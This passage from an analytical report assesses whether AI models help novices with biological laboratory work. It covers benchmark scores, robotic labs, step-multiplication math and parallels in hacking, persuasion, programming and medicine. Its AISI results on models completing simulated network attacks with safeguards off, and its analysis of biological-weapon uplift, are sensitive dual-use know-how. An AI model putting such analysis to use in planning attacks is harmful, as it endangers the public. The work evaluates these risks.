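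A third benchmark, *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), covers changes to published procedures, with 149 tasks based on changes that scientists had made in their own work. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the marks, and eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Opus 5 still missed about a quarter of the marks when only the best of its ten answers to each question was counted. Models did relatively well at drawing conclusions from evidence, and worse when the answer depended on an expert's sense of which approach was most likely to work. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so models may do better on everyday adjustments.

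*GeneBench-Pro*, a test of long genetic analyses, revealed a related weakness. Models often noticed a warning sign in the data but continued with an analysis that the sign should have ruled out. This could matter in a laboratory, where a person who misreads the first failure may waste weeks repeating it. The best-scoring model from outside the GPT family, Claude Opus 4.8, reached only 16.0% on the test.

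None of this shows that the models are worse than trained biologists. Sivakumar and colleagues did not test human experts, and Reilly and colleagues compared agents with one laboratory's decision, which may not have been the only sensible one. Experts scored only 22% on the VCT, so a model that scores 41% on a hard test might be better than most people or much worse. The low scores do show that the models make many mistakes, and the pattern of those mistakes shows where a user would have to catch them.

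### Epoch AI's criticism and the answer from robots

Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the tests that eight AI developers had used by June 2025 to judge biological risk. They argue that the tests do not address two of the sceptics' main objections. Written questions do not measure hands-on skill, and plans for obtaining equipment do not show that anyone could obtain it. A model could therefore pass every test even if its user had no suitable laboratory and lacked the skill to do the work.

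Ho and Berg consider the tests weak evidence that AI enables amateurs to build weapons, but they do not dismiss the possibility or conclude that the risk is small, because virologists consider hands-on skill important but not clearly more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. They recommend trials that include physical work, but warn that these can mislead too. An easy substitute task in a well-equipped laboratory may exaggerate AI's help, and a short trial may miss what a determined group could learn.

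Automated laboratories partly answer the first criticism. If a robot can follow a model's program, the person in charge does not need manual skill for that procedure. Liu and colleagues showed this for joining DNA, and Ginkgo showed it for thousands of repeated mixtures. Neither result answers the criticism about equipment, because both teams started with a working robot, suitable materials and people who knew how to prepare them. An attacker would have to buy and set up such a laboratory, or persuade the owner of one to run the work.

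Existing automation is also narrow. Experts interviewed for NTI described commercial robotic laboratories as "monomodular", meaning they can automate particular procedures but cannot switch between tasks as a human researcher does. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, states that a language model can plan the work and connect the tools, but the laboratory still needs instruments, robotics and reliable measurements.

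AISLE, a recent benchmark also described by DeepTech深科技, measured the gap between simulated and physical work. Seven models directed 4,079 real experiments in two automated laboratories. Most were simple chemistry, such as mixing liquids to match a target colour. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 at improving mixtures in simulation and 16.46 with real equipment. When the equipment began to measure liquids inaccurately without warning, models got back to the target in 12 of 20 runs. In one run, Claude worked out that something had changed but kept using the old data until the last round.

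AISLE also tested liquid transfer, which Olvera uses as an example of tacit knowledge. The models' combined success rate fell from 86.9% to 32.9% as the resin the robots had to transfer became thicker. Automation can replace a steady hand, but someone or something must still adjust the movement to the material. Even good results would not have settled whether automation can replace tacit knowledge in biology, because the tasks involved no living cells, which bring further problems such as contamination.

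The experts consulted by NTI expect larger changes within two to five years, when automated systems may design molecules, test them and learn from the results in a continuous cycle. Such systems could remove the need for the laboratory expertise that now limits who can turn a computer design into working biology. Today's robots provide only limited support for this forecast.

### Which chat-based results agents have overtaken

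Agents have weakened the findings of chat-based studies most for work that a computer can do and check.

| Task | Earlier chat-based finding | Newer evidence from agents | Is the earlier finding out of date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA and writing code | Many novices in Active Site's trial used the wrong DNA | Agents with tools design DNA accurately and write working robot programs | Largely, if the user gives the agent the task and its tools |
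| Running a standard procedure | Novices worked by hand | A robot joined DNA correctly three times out of three, with human preparation | Only in a suitably equipped laboratory |
| Responding to a failed experiment | Some novices repeated an unworkable plan | Agents interpret evidence fairly well but often choose the wrong next step | Partly |
| Growing cells by hand | AI probably gave modest help | No comparable trial with agents | Unknown |

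Specialised models also contribute to progress in the first row. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a biology model for approved organisations. NTI reports that, on a set of research tasks, the model's largest gains over GPT-5.4 were in designing materials for DNA cloning. Chatbots had often misled Active Site's participants in this kind of work.

Agents have so far changed the advice people get about manual laboratory work more than the work itself. Better advice could still raise novices' success rates, but the benchmarks don't measure by how much. In the near term, agents probably give the most help to people who already have a laboratory, because they can prepare materials, recognise some of the agent's mistakes and, if they have a robot, let it do the repetitive work. A novice at an ordinary bench gets a better plan but still has to notice problems such as dying cells.

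## How success at single steps adds up to success at the whole task

AI advice may make some steps of a laboratory task easier but not others. How much this helps depends on how the steps combine into end-to-end success, which means completing every step. Both sides of the argument use the same short calculation, and its result depends mainly on the assumptions behind it.

### Multiplying the steps

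Suppose a task has *n* steps, a person must succeed at all of them, and success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another. The chance of completing the task is then the product of the chances of success at each step. If each step has the same chance *p*, the product is *p*^*n*.

Olvera uses this formula to explain why biological weapons are hard to make. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1%. She concludes that the overall odds stay extremely low even if a language model helps with some of the steps.

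| Success rate at each step | All of seven steps | All of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 8% | 3% |
| 80% | 21% | 11% |
| 90% | 48% | 35% |
| 95% | 70% | 60% |

The formula also supports the trend argument. With ten steps, a rise from 50% to 60% at each step leaves overall success below 1%, and a trial with 77 people in each group would probably record no successes before or after the rise. The same ten-point rise from 80% to 90% takes overall success from 11% to 35%. Steady improvement at single steps can therefore have little visible effect on end-to-end results for a long time and then change them quickly.

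Olvera is right that the overall chance of success is low, but her conclusion is of little use for judging how much AI could raise it. If AI raised the chance of success at two of her seven steps from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing all seven would go from 0.8% to 2.5%. Almost everyone would still fail, but a thousand attempts would produce about 25 successes instead of eight.

### Second tries and unnoticed failures

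The formula allows only one try at each step, but real laboratory workers repeat steps that fail. A person with a 50% chance on each try has a 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, chance of succeeding at a step within three tries. Over seven steps, that raises the chance of overall success from 0.8% to 39%.

This large gain also assumes that people notice each failure, since otherwise they will carry on with bad material, and that each new try has the same chance of success as the first. The next table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time.

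| Seven steps, each with a 50% chance at the first try | Success at each step | Success at all seven |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 50% | 0.8% |
| Three tries, every failure noticed | 87.5% | 39% |
| Three tries, half of the failures noticed | 66% | 5% |
| Three tries, but a third of steps always fail and a third always succeed | 62.5% | 4% |

The last row uses a pattern found in AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. Trying again helps only with that last group.

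In Active Site's trial, people could try as many times as they liked, but many of those with AI were still using the wrong DNA in their last attempt. An AI system that recognised the failure and identified its cause might help these people more than one that wrote a better first plan.

Outside a trial, repeating a step is also harder. Olvera points out that biological materials spoil, equipment breaks down, and someone working in secret cannot easily call a technician. Opening a sample to check for failure can contaminate it or expose the person, but someone who skips the check may discover the failure only three steps later. A calculation that allows three tries at every step and ignores these difficulties therefore overestimates an attacker's chance of success, though allowing only one try underestimates it.

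### A step that AI does not improve

Overall success cannot exceed success at the hardest step. If one step of seven succeeds 5% of the time and AI cannot change that, overall success cannot rise above 5%, however good the advice on the other six. This is the best argument for expecting physical work to limit what AI can do.

However, the limit depends on how hard the remaining step is. Suppose AI raises the success rate of six of the seven steps from 50% to 95% and leaves the seventh unchanged. If the seventh succeeds 5% of the time, overall success rises from 0.08% to 3.7%. If it succeeds 50% of the time, overall success rises from 0.8% to 37%. AI multiplies success by 47 in both cases, but success becomes common only in the second. So sceptics have to show both that AI doesn't help with a step and that few people manage that step.

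In Active Site's trial, DNA assembly was a limit of this kind. Only 12 of the 77 people with AI managed it, so no more than 16% of the group could have completed all three core tasks. Fourteen people in the group produced the harmless virus. The group's actual completion rate for the core tasks was 5.2%, but if all 14 had also assembled the DNA, it would have been 18%, nearly three times the internet group's rate. Correcting this one weakness could therefore have turned the null result into a substantial gain, although hardly any advice would help all 14. The virus task would then have kept the rate from rising above 18%.

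### Able people succeed at many steps

The formula also assumes that people who succeed at one step are no more likely than others to succeed at the next. In practice, a careful person tends to do well at many steps. If half of a group succeeds at each step 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average is still 50%, but 24% of the group will complete seven steps, rather than the 0.8% the formula gives, nearly all of them from the more able half.

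Differences in ability also change how much AI adds. Suppose AI raises the success rate at each step from 90% to 95% for the able people in this invented group and from 10% to 25% for the others, so the average rises from 50% to 60%. Overall success then rises from 24% to 35%, a gain of 11 points and a ratio of about 1.5. If everyone had been equally able, the same rise in the average would have taken overall success from 0.8% to 2.8%, a gain of only two points but a ratio of 3.6. Multiplying the average success rates therefore understates how many people succeed and can overstate the uplift ratio.

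The trial's data fit this account. Active Site explains its main result as the product of the success rates for the three core tasks, but multiplying those rates predicts far fewer successes than occurred.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted if the tasks are independent | 0.9 people (1.2%) | 1.5 people (1.9%) |
| Predicted if only people who can grow cells can produce the virus | 1.7 people (2.2%) | 2.2 people (2.8%) |
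| Observed | 5 people (6.6%) | 4 people (5.2%) |

The second row accounts for the rule that only people who had kept cells alive could attempt the virus. This explains part of the gap, but the calculation still predicts that about four people would complete the core tasks, and nine did. Differences in skill probably explain much of the rest. In the internet group, five of the nine people who produced the virus (56%) also assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of the whole group. Hong and colleagues also found that statistical models predicted the data better when they gave each participant an individual level of skill.

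In the AI group, by contrast, only four of the 14 people who produced the virus also assembled the DNA. This smaller overlap is one reason the group did better at two of the core tasks but had fewer people complete all three. If the true overlap were the same in both groups, chance would produce a difference at least this large in that direction about one time in five, so the difference probably doesn't need an explanation.

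The trial also shows that multiplying uplift ratios can overstate the uplift for a set of tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.42-fold improvement for a typical task, which over three independent tasks would make 1.42³, or about 2.9. Their estimate for the core set was only 1.32, and 2.9 is above the top of its interval.

One reason is that the core tasks were not typical, since people with AI did slightly worse at assembling DNA. Multiplying the three observed ratios gives only 1.6. That product also counts the help with growing cells twice, because some of the people who produced the virus could attempt it only after AI had helped them keep cells alive. Without the ratio for growing cells, the product is 1.3. This is close to the statistical model's figure of 1.32 partly by luck, as that figure was calculated differently. But anyone who measures uplift on single tasks and multiplies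 the results should expect to overestimate the total in the same way.

The trial's planners anticipated part of this problem by assuming a moderate correlation of 0.40 between success at growing cells and success at producing the virus. If the tasks were fully independent, the success rates they assumed for each task would have given overall success of 13% without AI and 31% with it, a ratio of 2.4. The correlation raised the overall success rates to 18.8% and 40.4% and lowered the ratio to about 2.1.

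### Time horizons as a test of the formula

Few laboratory studies are large enough to show how success falls as tasks get longer, so the best data come from AI agents working on computers. METR asks skilled professionals to complete a task, records how long they take, and has agents attempt it several times. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which the agent succeeds half of the time. The agent usually works faster than the humans, so a two-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can run.

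Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, proposed an explanation for METR's early results. If an agent runs the same risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human, the task behaves like a series of many small, independent steps. An agent with a 50% horizon of *h* then completes a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*h*), so doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success.

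If every step of a task is equally risky, a model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5). METR's data can test this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Claude Opus 4.5 fitted much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's early figures as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, but the formula predicts 93 minutes at 80%. The model was therefore less reliable on short tasks than its 50% horizon would suggest if all steps were equally risky.

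By February 2026, Ord had dropped the assumption that AI agents fail at a constant rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* explains that an analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded him that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton's curves include a parameter, *k*, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if it falls. It was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. With a *k* of 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is about 44 minutes, still well above the measured 27, and Ord wrote that the model's results puzzled him.

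If Ord's revised view is right, simply multiplying the success rates of the steps underestimates success at very long tasks and overestimates it at short ones. Success at a long chain of steps depends most on high reliability at each short step, which is hard to estimate from the data. Two curves that fit METR's results about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

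Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, disputes whether such curves can show a falling failure rate. Suppose tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and each has its own constant failure rate. Agents rarely complete long, hard tasks, so most successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. The combined curve then makes agents look more reliable the further they get into a task, even though their failure rate doesn't fall within any single task.

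Results from repeated attempts give some support to this explanation. Zhao cites a finding that an agent's attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Zhao also finds signs that the failure rate may rise within tasks for some models, but this result depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data and on how human times are estimated. The preprint has a single author, and AI assistants derived much of its mathematics, so it is better evidence that the curves are ambiguous than that the failure rate rises.

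If agents fail by chance at each step, a second try or a slightly better model will often succeed, but if they fail because they cannot do certain tasks, progress depends on models that can. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives some evidence of progress on both kinds of failure. It attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

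### Where newer models stand

Horizons have grown so much that METR has had trouble measuring them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available. In May 2026, METR began warning on its page that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

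METR has since added much longer tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

These tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Their instructions contain what the agent needs, and a computer can check the results. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that AI ability varies greatly between types of task, and METR expects horizons for different kinds of paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The time a person takes may also be a poor measure of difficulty in biology, where a week-long experiment can be spent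 mostly waiting for cells to grow.

Even in computer work, results are weaker when success is harder to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff found none of the designs useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Choosing the next experiment after a failure is more like these tasks than like fixing a program that either runs or doesn't.

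Good results on short tasks are also a poor guide to results on longer ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks of increasing length and found that performance that looked good at eight steps could be close to collapse by 32. The product formula explains the drop, because an agent that succeeds at 95% of steps completes an eight-step task 66% of the time but a 32-step task only 19% of the time.

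### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

AI researchers have argued about a similar pattern for years. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if larger models have them, smaller models lack them, and nobody could predict them by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, a weak result for a current model would give little assurance that later models will lack them.

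Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. In arithmetic, for example, researchers often counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The score then behaves like *p*^*n*, which stays near zero and rises late even if the model gets steadily better at each digit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps largely turned into gradual improvement.

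Later work suggests that scoring does not explain every jump in performance. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang (2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their general error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even when smoother scores were used. Some jumps may therefore reflect real thresholds in what models can do, though others disappear when researchers measure smaller steps.

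For an attack, the all-or-nothing score is what matters, because an unfinished weapon harms nobody. A jump in that score would be a real jump in danger even if it came only from multiplying many gradual improvements. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument offers a way to anticipate the jump by measuring success at each step. The formula for a constant failure rate shows how quickly such a jump could happen on an eight-hour task.

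| 50% time horizon | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on an eight-hour task | 0.002% | 0.4% | 6% | 25% | 50% | 71% |

The horizon doubles from each column to the next, but nearly all of the increase in success comes after the second column. If horizons doubled every four months, success would go from 0.4% to 50% in a year. If they doubled every seven months, which is METR's estimate for the years since 2019, the same increase would take 21 months.

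Active Site's trial contains some of the finer measurements that this approach needs. Hong and colleagues tracked the small steps, at which the AI group was nearly always ahead, and also set an intermediate milestone for each task.

| Task | Ratio of success rates at the intermediate mark | Ratio for the finished task |
|---|---|---|
| Growing human cells | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 1.21 | 0.85 |
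| Producing a harmless virus | 0.99 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.97 | 1.58 |

If AI helped a little at every step, the advantage of using it should grow over the course of a task. It grew in two tasks and shrank in the other two, but too few people took part to conclude much from either result. Giving credit for partial progress makes it more plausible that AI helps modestly, but it doesn't show a large gain that the final scores missed.

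A flat end-to-end result near zero is therefore weak evidence about the next model. It would look much the same if every step were improving quickly, if none were, or if all but one were. A flat result at a 50% success rate would be far more informative, because improvement at the steps would raise that rate almost at once. In the trial, growing cells was the only core task with a success rate in this middle range, and AI probably helped with it.

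A flat result is also not evidence that a jump is coming. If the three core tasks were independent and equally hard, novices would need a success rate of about 79% at each for half of them to complete all three. People with AI reached 69%, 16% and 18%. The last two rates would have to rise more than fourfold, so if the trial is repeated with newer models, changes in those rates could be more informative than the number of people who complete all three tasks.

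## Other fields where early weak results were or were not overturned

Nobody appears to have repeated Active Site's trial with newer models, but researchers in other fields have revisited questions on which early AI systems did badly, and some of the early results did not last. One could argue that if weak results in similar fields were usually overturned within a year or two, the weak laboratory result probably will be too.

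To check whether an early weak result still holds, a later study should set the same task for the same kind of user and measure the result in the same way. Suppose a 2024 trial finds that beginners cook no better with a chatbot than with a recipe book, and in 2026 a robot wins a cookery competition. Machines have become better at cooking, but nobody has tested whether a chatbot now helps beginners.

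The field should also resemble laboratory work closely enough for its history to matter. In his essay for METR, Righetti notes that models' benchmark scores seem highly correlated across fields, and he therefore takes the laboratory trial as informative about other risks. By the same reasoning, evidence from hacking or medicine can count in biology. But correlated scores do not show that people gain equally from using the models across fields.

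### Hacking

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, July 2024) reported a trial with 62 employees of Meta, which makes the Llama models. Half specialized in attacking computer systems, and the others were technical staff without that background. Everyone spent an hour attacking a practice system with only search engines to help, then an hour attacking a different system of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B in a chat window. Each attack had several phases, such as mapping the network and exploiting a weakness.

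With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither change in phases completed was statistically significant, and no novice finished either challenge.

The trial was too imprecise to show that Llama gave novices no help. Wan and colleagues say that it could detect only large effects. Everybody worked without the model first, so practice may have inflated the model's measured benefit. Other factors may have reduced it, since some people may have been short of time in the second hour or reluctant to interrupt the model's answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's general account of its models, calls the uplift "insignificant", which readers could easily take to mean small.

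Models acting alone also did badly at first. The same team let Llama 3 models attack a Windows server, and in 85 runs every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. In April 2025 the training company Hack The Box held a contest between AI systems and 403 human teams. According to the company's own figures, reported in Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), the AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges but fell far behind on the final multi-step ones.

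AISI has the best repeated measurement, because it gives successive models tasks at fixed levels of difficulty. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the tasks meant for people with less than a year's experience. By 2025, the best models completed half of them.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 and never finished. A moderate gain in average steps thus accompanied a rise in complete attacks from none to 30% of attempts. The following month, according to AISI's *How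 fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts.

That network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it, whereas two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all of their completed runs. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a configuration error made the start easier than intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security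 Centre warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

These results overturn the early finding about models acting alone, but they do not repeat Meta's trial with people. As Help Net Security notes, AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. This omission may not matter much in hacking, because someone who can start such a model and connect it to a network no longer needs most of the skills that Meta's novices lacked. A novice at a laboratory bench can hand over the work only where a robot can do it. The history of hacking is therefore a reason to expect large gains once a model can do a task itself, but it is much weaker evidence of how useful the model's advice will become.

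### Persuasion

Early studies of AI persuasion gave mixed results. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), a review, cites one study in which GPT-4 wrote more persuasive messages than experts such as political consultants, and another in which Claude 3 Opus did no better than ordinary people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies comparing AI with people and found them about equally persuasive on average, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09).

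Six months later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported very different results. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, held a typed conversation with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

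Better models are only one possible reason for the change. The studies in the 2024 review compared written messages, while the new experiments used live conversation, which gives AI an advantage that doesn't show in a single message. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

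Earlier work also suggests that the format matters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Some of the apparent reversal may therefore come from a test that let AI use more of its existing abilities. A laboratory trial could produce a similar surprise if its participants used agents with design software instead of a chat window, even with the same underlying model.

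AI's advantage over human persuaders also shrank to 1.5 points when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

The early finding that AI messages gain little persuasive power from being tailored to the reader has held up better. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 personal information about its readers and found that its tailored messages were no more persuasive than general ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Responding to critics in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*,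 Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) wrote that they had tested one model with one method and that more powerful models might show an effect, which is much the same as the trend argument in biology.

The 2025 study of conversations did find a small benefit from tailoring. Across nearly 77,000 participants, tailoring added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. The earlier null result was overturned at least partly because a very large study can detect effects that a smaller one would miss, but the practical conclusion hardly changed. Some studies report larger benefits. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which messages adapted to readers' personalities were generally more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) still described evidence on both sides.

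*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, compared messages from 24 models and forecast that making models larger would not make their written messages much more persuasive. Nobody has cleanly tested this forecast. The later success of AI in conversation does not refute it, because the forecast was about single messages.

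### Software development

METR's trials of software developers come closest to repeating the same measurement with people. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

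METR began a second trial later that year, with newer tools. In 2026 it reported that programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. The slowdown has probably disappeared, but METR considers the new estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

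This kind of selection can hide a large benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save a quarter of the total time, but if the programmer submits only the other five tasks, the trial will find no benefit. METR therefore thinks the true gain is probably larger than its estimates.

A future laboratory trial could have the same problem. Students who now use AI for most of their work may not volunteer for an eight-week trial if they have an even chance of being assigned to work without it. Those who do volunteer may be unusually good at working without AI, in which case AI would appear less useful than it is to other people.

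Using field data, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but finished releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A release also needs testing, review and decisions about what to build, so writing code faster may move the delay to those steps. The early slowdown therefore looks thoroughly overturned if judged only by coding activity, but downloads might show little change.

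### Medical advice for lay people

In medicine, models have long answered exam questions well, but the people who consult them have not always benefited. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever sources they would normally use at home.

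When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, compared with fewer than 34.5% for people using the same models. The models alone chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. The people with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure.

The transcripts show why participants did not make full use of the models' knowledge. People left out important symptoms, and they often failed to pick the right suggestion when a model offered several. The researchers also tried using a language model to simulate the patients, but the simulations did not predict how badly real people would do. A developer who had tested only with examination questions or simulated users would have missed the problem.

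The trial used chatbots from 2024, and no known trial has repeated it with 2026 models. Some improvement seems likely, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models handle the poor prompts that novices write in the laboratory better. But a model that asks better questions depends on the user's answers, and the user must still decide whether to trust its advice.

### What the cases have in common

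| Case | Early finding | Later finding | Years between | Same thing measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, novices with AI | No significant help (2024) | No repeat identified | — | — |
| Hacking, models alone | Under 9% of apprentice-level tasks (2023) | 50% of such tasks (2025); whole simulated attacks (2026) | About 2 to 3 | Yes for the tasks; the full attacks are a new test |
| Persuasion, AI against people | Mixed results, parity on average (2024 and 2025) | AI beats experts (2026) | 1 to 2 | No: conversation replaced written messages |
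| Persuasion, tailored messages | No detectable gain (2024) | Gain of 0.43 points (2025) | 1 | Partly: the later study was larger and used conversation |
| Software, experienced programmers | 19% slower with AI (early 2025) | Probably faster, by an unknown amount (2026) | About 1 | Nearly, but programmers withheld tasks |
| Medicine, lay people with AI | No better than controls (2025) | No repeat identified | — | — |

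In both clear reversals, AI did the work itself, either attacking the network or talking to the person it was trying to persuade, so no novice had to understand its advice and act on it. Where people had to work with AI, the evidence either shows a partial reversal or includes no second measurement. Written biology tests are an exception because measured uplift on them rose, but a novice could often succeed on them by copying what the model wrote.

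The reversals also tend to look smaller when researchers measure something closer to the final goal. Opinions moved a great deal during a conversation but much less over ten months, and programmers wrote far more code, but the amount of software they finished rose much less. Anyone who expects the laboratory result to be overturned should therefore say which result they mean. Novices might soon choose the right materials much more often, while the number who finish the whole workflow rises more slowly.

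### Selective memory

These cases are not a random sample of early weak results. People remember reversals because they are surprising, and researchers have more reason to revisit a question when a new model does something impressive. If a second study finds the same weak effect as the first, few people will hear about it.

Selective memory can distort a count of overturned results. Suppose 20 early studies found AI to be of little use, and later studies overturned five of them. If people remember four of the five that were overturned but only three of the 15 that stood, they will recall seven cases, four of which were overturned. They will conclude that weak results are usually overturned, although three quarters stood.

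Sceptics can also choose their evidence selectively, by quoting METR's 2025 slowdown without the second trial or by treating the medical result as confirmed merely because nobody has tested it again. A weak result that has not been retested has been neither overturned nor upheld. The count also depends on which later study people accept as the follow-up. In persuasion, the meta-analysis of December 2025 suggests parity, while the experiments of June 2026 suggest a clear lead for AI, and someone could cite either as the current evidence.

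### The closest match to a novice in a laboratory

METR's programmers knew their work far better than the AI did at the start, so they are more like trained biologists than novices. The persuasion experiments had no human user. Meta's trial is a better match because its novices used a chatbot, with a search engine as the alternative, and had to complete a chain of steps, each of which gave them some sign of whether it had worked. But they had only an hour, and models can now do that kind of work on their own.

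The medical trial is probably the closest parallel to Active Site's trial. Its participants lacked training, could not hand over the task, and had to describe a situation they didn't fully understand. In both trials, the models' strong results on their own did not carry over to the people using them. But a medical conversation takes minutes, and participants never learned whether they had been right, whereas the laboratory novices had eight weeks to notice mistakes and try again. That should have made it easier for the novices to benefit from good advice, although having to work with their hands made it harder.

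The best matches are therefore the two cases that no one has repeated. The other fields give reason to expect newer models to help novices more, especially with work at a computer, but little idea of how much more or how soon. Repeating the medical trial would be an easy way to learn something about this, because it needs no laboratory and takes each participant little time. If people using 2026 models still did no better than the control group, better answers alone would seem less likely to help novices succeed in the laboratory. If participants came close to the models' own scores, that would remove one of the main reasons to expect another weak laboratory result.

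## Which version of a model a study tests, and how soon open models catch up

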